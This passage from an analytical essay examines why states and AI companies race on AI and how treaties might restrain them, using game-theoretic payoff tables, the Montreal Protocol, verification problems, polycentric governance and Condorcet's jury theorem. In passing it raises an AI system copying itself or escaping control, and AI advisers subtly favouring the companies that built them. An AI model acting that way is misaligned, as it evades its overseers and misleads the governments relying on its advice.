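In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, their knowledge of how they compare. Teams that know they are closely matched cut their safety to almost nothing, while teams without that knowledge choose a moderate level. Publishing the results of capability tests could therefore make a race worse, unless the same openness helped the teams reach an agreement, a possibility that is not included in the model.

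If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low (below 1/7 in this example), three teams are slightly safer than two, because the best of three is likely to be more capable and can be more cautious. A higher μ also improves safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, firms then probably need to give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety.

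All the teams in the model agree about the danger, but their enmity can still depend on what they believe. According to The Korea Times, Amodei warns in his essay that the whole world would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI. In the model, that belief would mean high enmity. If Amodei came to expect China to use its AI harmlessly, the enmity would fall, and so would the reason to race.

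Some evidence suggests that people behave like the teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the player, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices can arise from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum, as well as from a taste for risk. However, the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, whereas a reckless AI developer would endanger everyone.

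### Five conditions for a trap

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI has the same structure as overfishing or an arms race. A situation of this kind meets five conditions:

1. Several actors decide independently, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each actor chooses between restraint and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays more than restraint, whatever the others do.
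4. Everyone would do better if all held back than if all pressed ahead.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement, for instance because cheating is hard to detect.

Together, these five conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players and no way to enforce an agreement. Dasdan proves that the only stable outcome is for everyone to press ahead. The list is mainly useful for checking proposed remedies, since a remedy that leaves all five conditions in place will fail.

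It is less clear that AI meets all five conditions. A company or country that expects to win might prefer racing over shared restraint, and the fourth condition would then fail. Dasdan replies that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, which makes the expected value of winning negative. But if so, an actor whose rivals are all holding back would do better to hold back too, and the third condition fails instead. Dasdan acknowledges that universal restraint could be stable without the third condition.

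One of Dasdan's own examples has this problem. In a bank run, savers rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and the bank collapses. But a saver who is sure everyone else will leave their money in has no reason to withdraw. A bank run is therefore closer to an assurance game, and governments largely solved it for ordinary savers by insuring deposits.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that calls cooperation on AI nearly impossible, gives a less abstract account. It groups the barriers under four headings: deadlock between the United States and China, weak international institutions, the imbalance between companies and regulators, and the decline of shared facts and values.

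The imbalance is partly financial. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major private labs spend in a week. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' worldwide capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Most regulators cannot afford the computing power to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers tell them. Even governments that wanted a deal would therefore struggle to enforce it against their own companies.

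Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. That prediction fits poorly with the view that conflicting interests are the only obstacle, because a disaster can change what two rival countries believe about the danger without ending their rivalry. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, so their paper gives some support to the view that beliefs are the obstacle.

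### Why a deal needs verification

Two states that both want a deal may still fail to make one if neither can check what the other is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma between State A and State B, a state that raced in secret while the other held back would get 4 points instead of 3. A penalty could cancel that gain, but only if someone detected the cheating. The penalty would have to be above 2 points if the chance of detection were 50 percent, and above 10 points if it were 10 percent. The threat of retaliation in later rounds has the same weakness, because a state cannot retaliate against cheating it has not noticed.

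Verification also matters in an assurance game, where doubt about the other state can be enough to make both race.

Arms control agreements have usually covered only what the parties could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, an example given by The New Indian Express, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where nobody could detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei's essay takes SALT as the model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Dasdan adds that developers can copy model weights and train models in secret.

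Inspectors would therefore have to go inside, as Amodei's evaluators would. The essay compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. But a bank supervisor works for a government the bank has to obey, whereas a treaty would need inspectors that two rival powers both trusted. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a company is not racing may also see enough to help its competitors catch up. That may be one reason China will not let outsiders examine confidential model weights. Inspectors would be less of a threat if they reported only whether a company was complying, not how capable its models were.

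### Adding the risk of catastrophe to the payoffs

The payoff table for State A and State B left out the danger of a catastrophe. Suppose that if either state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and gives both states −10 instead of their payoff in the table. A state that races alone then gets 4 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which averages 4 − 14p. The other payoffs change in the same way, except when both states hold back, because then there is no catastrophe.

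| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − 11p, 4 − 14p |
| **State A races** | 4 − 14p, 1 − 11p | 2 − 12p, 2 − 12p |

If State B races, State A still does better by racing, since 2 − 12p is more than 1 − 11p for any p below 1. But if State B holds back, racing beats the 3 that State A gets from also holding back only if p is below 1/14, or about 7 percent. The game stays a prisoner's dilemma below that point and becomes an assurance game above it.

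Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to The Business Times. This differs slightly from p, the chance of catastrophe if someone races. But a state that put p at 25 percent would expect a payoff of only 0.5 from racing alone, so it would want to slow down if its rival did and keep racing otherwise, a position roughly similar to Amodei's.

However, the two states may disagree about p. The next table shows what a state expects to get if it estimates p at 2 percent or at 20 percent.

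| This state | The other state | Expected payoff if p is 2% | Expected payoff if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 3.72 | 1.2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.78 | −1.2 |
| Races | Races | 1.76 | −0.4 |

If State B believes the 2 percent figure, it will race regardless of what State A does. State A believes the 20 percent figure and would much prefer that both hold back. But if State A knows what State B thinks, it expects State B to race. It then races too, even though it expects a loss, because the −0.4 it expects from racing is better than the −1.2 it expects from holding back alone. The two states would score every outcome identically and differ only in a forecast, but to an outsider this would look like an ordinary conflict of interest.

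Persuading State B that p is 20 percent would make restraint possible but not certain, because each state would still need some confidence that the other would hold back. Holding back is the better choice on average if the chance that the other state does so is more than (1 − p)/(13p). This threshold is 31 percent if both states put p at 20 percent, 69 percent if they put it at 10 percent, and almost 100 percent if they put it at just over 7 percent. The more dangerous both states believe a race to be, the less trust they need in each other and the less precise their verification has to be. Dasdan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using an index of coordination difficulty, on which AI scores about 4,000 if the actors take the risk of catastrophe seriously and about 1,000 if they discount it. But the index measures the stakes as well as the temptation to race, and greater stakes can weaken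 that temptation.

The choice to race also depends on how large each side believes the prize to be. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). If a lone racer could expect 13 points instead of 4, racing alone would beat shared restraint until p reached about 43 percent. Beliefs also affect behavior in a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, which The New Indian Express describes. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but having fewer chips does not make it stop. By that reasoning, evidence about AI accidents might do more to slow China down than export controls.

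Whether a state thinks racing is in its interest therefore depends partly on what it believes about the danger and the prize. This weakens the claim that conflicting interests would cause a race whatever governments believed, but does not refute it, because two states with identical beliefs still race below the 7 percent threshold.

The threshold depends on invented numbers. If a catastrophe left each state with −96 instead of −10, the threshold would be 1 percent. The model also has only two states, which choose once and act as single agents. Real governments can respond to each other over time and may not control their own companies. With many states, the one least worried about a catastrophe could start the race for everyone, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

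The model also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If State A thought that joining the race would raise the risk from 20 percent to more than about 27 percent, it would do better to hold back alone, even though State B would then take the lead.

The example also assumes that both states gain equally from holding back together. A freeze would suit the leader better, which is close to Beijing's complaint about Amodei's plan. Suppose both states put p at 15 percent, but a freeze is worth 3 to State A and only 1.5 to State B, because it keeps State B in second place. State B would get 1.9 by racing alone, so it would race. State A would then race too, leaving each with 0.2. The two states agree about the danger here, so their interests alone cause the race. But a freeze would leave State A 2.8 better off than a race, and State B would accept one for a payment of a little more than 0.4,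 as long as State A could stop paying if State B raced.

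## The view that good rules and bargains can overcome disagreement

In that example, State A's payment would end the race without changing either government's beliefs or values. Some people see such bargains as the usual way for parties who disagree to act together. They think the result depends more on the rules for making decisions and the deals available than on how much the parties differ.

### Villages that share a forest

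Some of the evidence comes from villages in Nepal that share a forest. Every household loses if the forest disappears, but each gains by cutting more than its share of the wood, so the villagers face a collective action problem. Varughese and Ostrom (2001), in *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, studied 18 groups of forest users. They examined whether differences among a group's members in wealth, in caste and ethnicity, and in distance from the forest predicted the group's level of collective activity, such as limiting harvests and guarding the forest. These differences were not strong predictors.

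Varughese and Ostrom concluded that differences within a group are a challenge that good rules can overcome. A group might, for example, ask for less guard duty from households that live far away and collect little wood. But this works only if the people who control the group's decisions themselves gain from putting time and effort into better rules.

Eighteen groups are too few to show that difference does no harm. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 before the usual statistical tests can distinguish it from chance, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, Poteete and Ostrom (2004) drew on the wider work of a forest research network and concluded only that some forms of difference do not harm some forms of collective action. They add that rules can compensate for differences or reduce them.

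Researchers still disagree about this, partly because they define "difference" differently. The US National Academies distinguish inequality in wealth from inequality in what members sacrifice, what they gain, and what they could earn elsewhere. Farmers at the top of an irrigation canal have different reasons to cooperate from farmers at the bottom, even if they are equally rich.

Other field studies are less encouraging. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 forest communities in Himachal Pradesh, India, found that villagers could cooperate without caste loyalty, but that very high wealth inequality can reduce cooperation. Cooperation also suffered where ability and incentive did not go together. *Heterogeneity and Collective Action for Forest Management* (Nagendra, 2011) reports that field research generally finds differences of any kind to be a challenge to cooperation.

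Groups may also cooperate under rules that some members had little part in making. In a survey of eight Nepalese forest groups, *Social inequality and collective action* found that people from lower-caste households were less likely to belong to the decision-making body. Countries without frontier AI companies could similarly have little part in making the rules for AI.

Villagers can also watch one another, which governments mostly can't do. A neighbour with an extra load of wood is easy to spot, but it is hard to verify what happens inside a foreign data centre. The forest studies are therefore good evidence that unequal people can cooperate, but they provide little evidence about whether rival states can do so at a distance.

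### When one party gains enough to act alone

Nagendra notes that theorists have been more optimistic about economic inequality than field researchers have. The best-known argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). For example, if a safety measure costs 12 and brings ten states a benefit of 2 each, none of them will pay for it alone. But if one state gets 15 of the total benefit of 20 and the other nine share the remaining 5, that state gains 3 by paying the full cost itself. The others then have little reason to contribute, and Olson remarked that small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones in this way.

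Inequality helps only if the party that gains most from the measure does not also lose most from it. State A might gain a great deal from a safer world, but a slowdown in AI would hurt mainly its own companies, so its large stake could equally make it the main obstacle.

The United States was in the happier position in the 1980s, when governments began to negotiate over the ozone layer.

### What governments signed in Montreal

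Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

The theory was still unproven when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had by then shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Scientists had found a seasonal "hole" over Antarctica, but most considered it an anomaly because it did not fit their models. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering", according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal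 and Kyoto*, which compares the ozone treaty with the much less successful Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

Countries' interests divided them along the same lines as their beliefs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so it had already made some of the cuts a treaty would require. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of a French chemical company. Poorer countries had other priorities and had contributed little to the problem, which an Indian diplomat described to Benedick as "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

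The American side wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent, and the European Community wanted only to freeze them. They settled on a 50 percent cut by the end of the 1990s and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. According to *Global environmental politics*, 24 countries and the European Community signed the agreement.

### How the treaty changed incentives

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how three features of the treaty made it stronger over time. Without them, it might have gone no further than a 50% cut in CFCs.

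One rule let members trade the controlled chemicals only with other members, so a country that needed CFCs but did not make them had a good reason to join.

The ten states in the public goods game show why this can be powerful. Each state that contributes loses 7 units, because it gives 10 and gets 3 back. If every contributor restricts trade with every holdout, each holdout loses 2 units per contributor, and the contributors lose nothing from the restrictions. A holdout facing three contributors loses 6 units in trade, which is still less than the 7 it would lose by contributing. With four contributors it loses 8, so it does better to join. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and the difficulty is now to get the first four states to join. The Montreal negotiators dealt with this problem by having the treaty take effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds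 of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

Trade limits did not work on every country. China and India could make their own CFCs, and they might have supplied a group of countries outside the treaty. Forecasters expected the two to account for a third of world consumption by 2008. At first, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world to join, even though the treaty gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply.

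Payments brought in the remaining countries. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and gave those countries half the seats on its executive committee. China joined immediately, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. By early 1999 richer countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund.

Because the fund would pay for closing or converting factories, countries lost little by building more of them first. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, and the fund's committee then tightened its rules. A government that expected payment for slowing down AI might speed up beforehand to be paid more.

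The third feature was a way to tighten the rules without starting again. Once the treaty covers a chemical, two-thirds of the members can vote to phase it out faster, as long as the majority includes most of the richer and most of the poorer members. The decision binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Through this procedure the 50 percent cut in CFCs became a complete phase-out in richer countries by 1996. (Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.)

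The treaty has since eliminated more than 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). The ozone layer heals slowly, and weather still causes large swings from year to year. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the levels of these chemicals that were in the atmosphere in 2000.

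### Whether the rules deserve the credit

Someone who blames conflicting interests for the lack of AI rules could accept this story and reply that the leading power had an interest in acting. Sunstein gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Full treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
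| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Loss of ozone by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Loss of ozone by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent even if no other country did anything. That makes it an example of Olson's party with enough at stake to act alone, and Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. In the race between State A and State B, by contrast, a state that holds back alone gets its worst result.

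Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted to make the treaty look good. Daniel Magraw, responding to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as a method. But officials' belief that the benefits far exceeded the costs matters more for explaining what the American government did than whether the figures were right.

The bottom row of the table shows that the rules deserve some credit. If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed the damage by a few decades, but by 2100 growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if it had done nothing. It needed other countries to cut emissions too, and many of them would not have made the same cuts without trade limits or payments. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that rules can turn one country's willingness into a worldwide agreement, but much weaker evidence that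 they can make two rivals willing to cooperate when both would rather race.

Beliefs mattered too. Governments did not need to agree about the danger to take a first step, but they probably did need to for the larger one. They agreed to the 50 percent cut while the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was unproven. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning and that CFCs were responsible, and the complete phase-out came after that. This order of events only partly supports Benedick, who calls an accepted common body of data "the prerequisite for a political solution", which sounds like the view that governments must first agree about the danger. The treaty helped governments reach agreement by setting up expert panels to review the evidence regularly.

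No one knew the threshold for ozone collapse, either. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any effect before the ozone there suddenly collapsed. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, that kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation, but their players had no trade limits, payments or majority votes.

### Substitutes and producers

DeSombre rejects the common criticism that ozone was an easy case because companies already had substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and began again only in 1986, during negotiations. In 1988, a year after the treaty was signed, DuPont and others announced substitutes at competitive prices for some uses. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and companies would not have developed them without a treaty that guaranteed customers. Sunstein puts more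 weight on the progress American companies had made by 1986, which he thinks helped change their minds about regulation. The two accounts differ on timing, but in both, companies expected to be able to sell substitutes.

That expectation is hard to reproduce for AI. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so a CFC producer could keep its customers. A company that stops building more capable models has no equivalent to sell, except perhaps narrower systems that do part of the same work. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that substitutes made the treaty such a good bargain that rich countries could afford to pay poor ones to join, and that the same is probably not true of climate change.

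The treaty's members had a far harder time when they turned to methyl bromide, a pesticide, even though the rules were much the same. American producers and farmers strongly opposed a ban, and experts disagreed about whether alternatives would work.

The small number of CFC producers also made coordination easier. AI is fairly similar in this respect, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. But states are rivals over AI, whereas no government in 1987 thought CFCs would decide which country dominated the next century.

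Enforcement was imperfect even for the ozone treaty. DeSombre cites industry estimates that smugglers may have supplied up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use in the 1990s. The treaty could still work because ozone damage depends on the total amount of chemicals, so a small amount of cheating does little harm. If a single secret AI project could cause a catastrophe or win the AI race, a treaty that was 80 percent effective might be of little use.

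### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

DuPont supported an international freeze on CFCs without accepting that there was a crisis. In 1987 its representatives told Congress that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But American law already restricted the company and seemed likely to become stricter, and DuPont wanted its foreign competitors to face limits too. Environmentalists wanted the limits to protect people from cancer, and neither side had to persuade the other of its reasons.

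In a 1995 article, Sunstein named such deals "incompletely theorized agreements". People agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest principle, without settling the deeper reasons. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have duties to nature, others because a rare plant might yield a medicine. A law that protects the plant satisfies both groups, but writing one of these reasons into the law might lose the votes of people who hold the other.

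On this view, governments don't need common values before they can act. They could agree that AI companies must guard their model weights, for instance, even if one government feared terrorists, another feared foreign spies, and a third feared that an AI system might copy itself.

Agreements of this kind are vulnerable when circumstances change. If a company proposed to let AI agents run its security, the government worried about spies might welcome the idea, while the one worried about AI escaping would be alarmed. They could not resolve the dispute by consulting the text they had both signed. Such agreements therefore suit specific actions better than broad principles, and they need a procedure for unforeseen cases. The two-thirds vote in the ozone treaty partly serves that purpose.

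### The least willing party

A two-thirds vote is unusual in diplomacy. The autonomous weapons talks, for instance, run on consensus. In a 1980 study of fisheries, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described how such a rule limits agreements, which he called the law of the least ambitious programme. If all the significant parties must agree, and each judges a measure only on its own merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. If five states would accept cuts of up to 95, 80, 50, 30 and 0 percent, the agreed cut will be 0 percent, even though the average of their limits is 51.

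The Montreal Protocol looks like an exception. Europe asked for a freeze and accepted a cut of 50 percent. One explanation is that the freeze was an opening position, not a true limit. Sunstein quotes a history of the negotiations that gives most of the credit to American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months. The other explanation involves Underdal's second condition. States were not judging the cuts only on their merits, because access to trade depended on joining, as did funding for poorer states later.

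This suggests two ways to achieve more under a consensus rule. Negotiators can offer the reluctant party something it wants, such as a payment or a concession on another issue, or they can make refusal worse for it. Neither helps much if that party cares more about the measure than about anything the others can offer or withhold, though the others can still leave.

### Treaties among the willing

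States have twice negotiated weapons bans outside the forum that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. In 1996 the forum's members could agree only to restrict landmines, not ban them. Canada then invited every government that wanted a ban to come back and sign one the next year, and 122 did so in December 1997. Ten years later, Norway began a separate process to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the forum's members failed to agree even to negotiate a ban. In December 2008, 94 states signed the resulting treaty in Oslo.

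Underdal's law still held, but the least enthusiastic party was now one of the states that had chosen to attend. Those states could write much stronger rules because the opponents were absent.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters argue that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among states that have not signed, and that it binds its members in any case. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. An agreement among willing states is also least stable where its members feel threatened by a state outside it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

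A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain. It could still do some good if its members controlled something the outsiders needed, such as a large market or the machines that make advanced chips. But this leverage has limits. If each of nine members imposes a trade penalty of 2, an outsider loses 18. That is enough to deter a state that gains 7 by staying out, but not one that expects to gain 20 from winning a race.

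### Disagreement at home

Two governments that reach a bargain may still be unable to carry it out. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which negotiators bargain both with each other and with their own legislatures, industries and voters. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would get enough support at home.

Suppose State A's legislature would accept a cut of 10 to 40 percent in the computing power companies use to train AI, and State B's would accept 30 to 60 percent. Any figure from 30 to 40 would pass in both. If an election then lowered State A's maximum to 20, no treaty would be possible, even if both negotiators personally thought 35 was ideal. A narrower range of acceptable terms, or win-set, can also help a state in bargaining. If State A's maximum fell only to 30, its negotiator could truthfully say that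 nothing higher would pass, and State B would have to settle for 30, the lowest figure its legislature would accept.

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The Senate voted 95–0 against the approach that became the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States never ratified the protocol. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can often drop them just as easily.

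In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 for aggressive action to protect the ozone layer, but the Reagan administration was divided. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted strict controls, and the White House budget office resisted them. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) treats the negotiations as a contest within the administration over regulation itself. According to Sunstein, the president's economic advisers broke the deadlock with a study showing that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost.

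A win-set can therefore grow as well as shrink. Falkner (2005) describes how leading chemical companies first opposed binding international rules and later supported them. DeSombre attributes the change in the United States partly to domestic law, as in DuPont's case. By that logic, a country that regulated its own AI companies first would give up some of its lead but might also turn those companies into supporters of a treaty.

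## The view that disagreement protects against shared mistakes

Almost every government can join a treaty that contains a mistake, and they then make that mistake together. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change let companies earn tradable credits by cutting greenhouse gas emissions in poorer countries. One of these gases, HFC-23, is a by-product of making refrigerants. As Ostrom reports in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from destroying HFC-23 as from selling the refrigerants. Some seem to have produced the gas mainly to collect the credits, and HFC-23 came to account for almost 30 percent of the credit market.

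Because of cases like this, some people think disagreement between governments is a form of protection. If countries follow different policies, they won't necessarily all make the same mistake, and results from other countries may help expose one country's mistake. They also worry that an authority strong enough to impose one policy on the world would be hard to remove if it went wrong.

### Many centres of authority

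Elinor Ostrom, who also worked on the study of Nepal's forests, spent decades researching what she and her colleagues called polycentric systems. In such a system, many authorities of different sizes, from village councils to international bodies, make rules in their own areas. They are formally independent, but they compete, make contracts with one another and sometimes take their conflicts to a central body.

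In the 1950s, critics thought that American cities with dozens of small governments were chaotic and that those governments should be merged. Ostrom's group tested this by comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. They never found a large department that provided better direct services to citizens than the smaller ones. Ostrom's explanation is that small units know local conditions and can learn from each other's trial and error, while larger ones can deal with free riders and "local tyrants". *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* also argues that policies adopted only at a global scale are unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and firms.

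Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare good AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. Some efforts will duplicate others, but they see this as a source of "natural experiments" in which some rules succeed and others fail. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls global uniformity "epistemically unwise" because it would end this kind of learning. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that an interest group finds it harder to capture many authorities than one.

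Different rules can also have the same effect. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes four approaches to AI transparency that look incompatible, but all let people examine, contest and correct decisions that affect them. Governments that accepted each other's results could cooperate without first agreeing on a single text.

The police studies are only partly relevant to AI, because a bad police department does little harm to the next city. Climate change is a closer comparison, and Ostrom is more cautious about it. She acknowledges that local efforts had not yet greatly reduced global emissions, and that strict rules in one place can push polluting industries to another. She still wants a global treaty, but she objects to doing nothing until there is one.

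### What independent judgement adds

The mathematical case for disagreement goes back to Condorcet. Suppose three judges must decide whether an AI model is safe to release, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. If two of the judges copy the third, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, because the group has made only one independent judgement.

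The majority's accuracy rises with more judges, to 83.7 percent for five and about 92 percent for eleven. Condorcet's jury theorem generalizes this result. If the judges are independent, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority's accuracy rises toward 100 percent as an odd-sized group grows. Both conditions matter. If each judge were right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three would be right 35 percent of the time and a majority of eleven only 25 percent.

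Governments probably don't meet the condition of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never communicate can still make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. Suppose the evidence about a model is sound 80 percent of the time, and each judge is right 85 percent of the time when it is sound and 10 percent of the time when it is misleading. Each judge is then right 70 percent of the time overall, and a majority of three is right about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 78 percent if their errors were independent. Even a majority of a million judges would be right only about 80 percent of the time, because about 90 percent of them would be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading.

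Governments share a good deal of evidence about AI. Kerry and colleagues list international expert reports and a network of safety institutes. Most regulators also depend on what the same few developers tell them. AI advisers could become another shared source of error. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that such advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. If many governments consulted the same model, they would all receive the same slanted advice.

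However, independence is not always worth keeping. If a shared scientific panel made each government right 80 percent of the time instead of 70, three governments that followed the panel would do better than three that voted independently without it. The panels set up under the ozone treaty may have been worth having for this reason, even though they made governments' judgements more alike.

It is harder to say whether governments are right more often than not. Nobody can score their forecasts of an AI catastrophe that has not happened, and a government with a large AI industry may judge a model safe because that answer is profitable. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. It may help with a belief disagreement about whether a model is dangerous, but it can help decide whether a safer decade is worth a delay to new medicines only if that question also has a correct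 answer.

### Voting together or acting separately

Condorcet's judges disagree, but they then vote and act on one decision. The theorem therefore supports independent judgement, but not different policies. The table shows three ways that three governments, each right 70 percent of the time, could decide whether to allow a new kind of AI system.

| | Chance that all three are wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong |
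|---|---|---|
| All copy one government | 30% | 30% |
| Each follows its own independent judgement | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| All follow the majority of their independent judgements | 21.6% | 21.6% |

On average, 2.1 of the three governments are right whether they act separately or copy one another. But acting separately almost guarantees that at least one chooses well, and the others can then copy it if mistakes are visible and repairable. If a single wrong decision could permanently harm everyone, acting separately is by far the worst method, for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse.

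A majority vote is the safest of the three methods in that case, but the outvoted government has to obey.

### Power that nobody can remove

Making outvoted governments obey takes power, and some writers, including the economist Bryan Caplan, fear that power more than the mistakes it would prevent. Caplan wrote *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In excerpts that Econlib (2005) published earlier, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

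Caplan asks whether this was luck. A totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders finds successors who will keep it going. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind, and what the leaders see there weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. Caplan therefore concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government".

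The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad. The possibility that people will leave can restrain a government even if few do, and a world government would not face this restraint. But *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), a study of how groups hand over decisions to a central authority, notes that the threat of exit is a weaker deterrent when a departure does the central authority little harm.

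80,000 Hours argues that AI could make concentrated power far more durable. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the workers' jobs, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. A dictator's death might not help either if AI systems kept enforcing the dictator's values. Even well-meaning rulers could do lasting damage. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

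A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, shares the fear of global totalitarianism but guesses that even under a world government, the chance of it within a century or two would be far below 50 percent. Most AI treaties would fall far short of world government. The ozone treaty binds nearly every country, yet it has no army and nobody has used it to seize power. A body that inspected data centres would need more authority, but the danger would be much greater if it also controlled the only advanced AI systems.

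A lack of coordination does not keep power dispersed either. 80,000 Hours describes an imaginary future in which the American government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all the country's AI development under one secret council. Within a few years, the executives who dominate the council are powerful enough to dictate terms to other nations. In this scenario, rivalry between countries concentrates power without any global agreement. 80,000 Hours concedes that concentration could reduce some risks, since a sole developer would have no competitor to outrun, but it does not accept that the only choice is between dictatorship and disaster.

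### When one mistake is enough

The main argument on the other side comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks many cities would not have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

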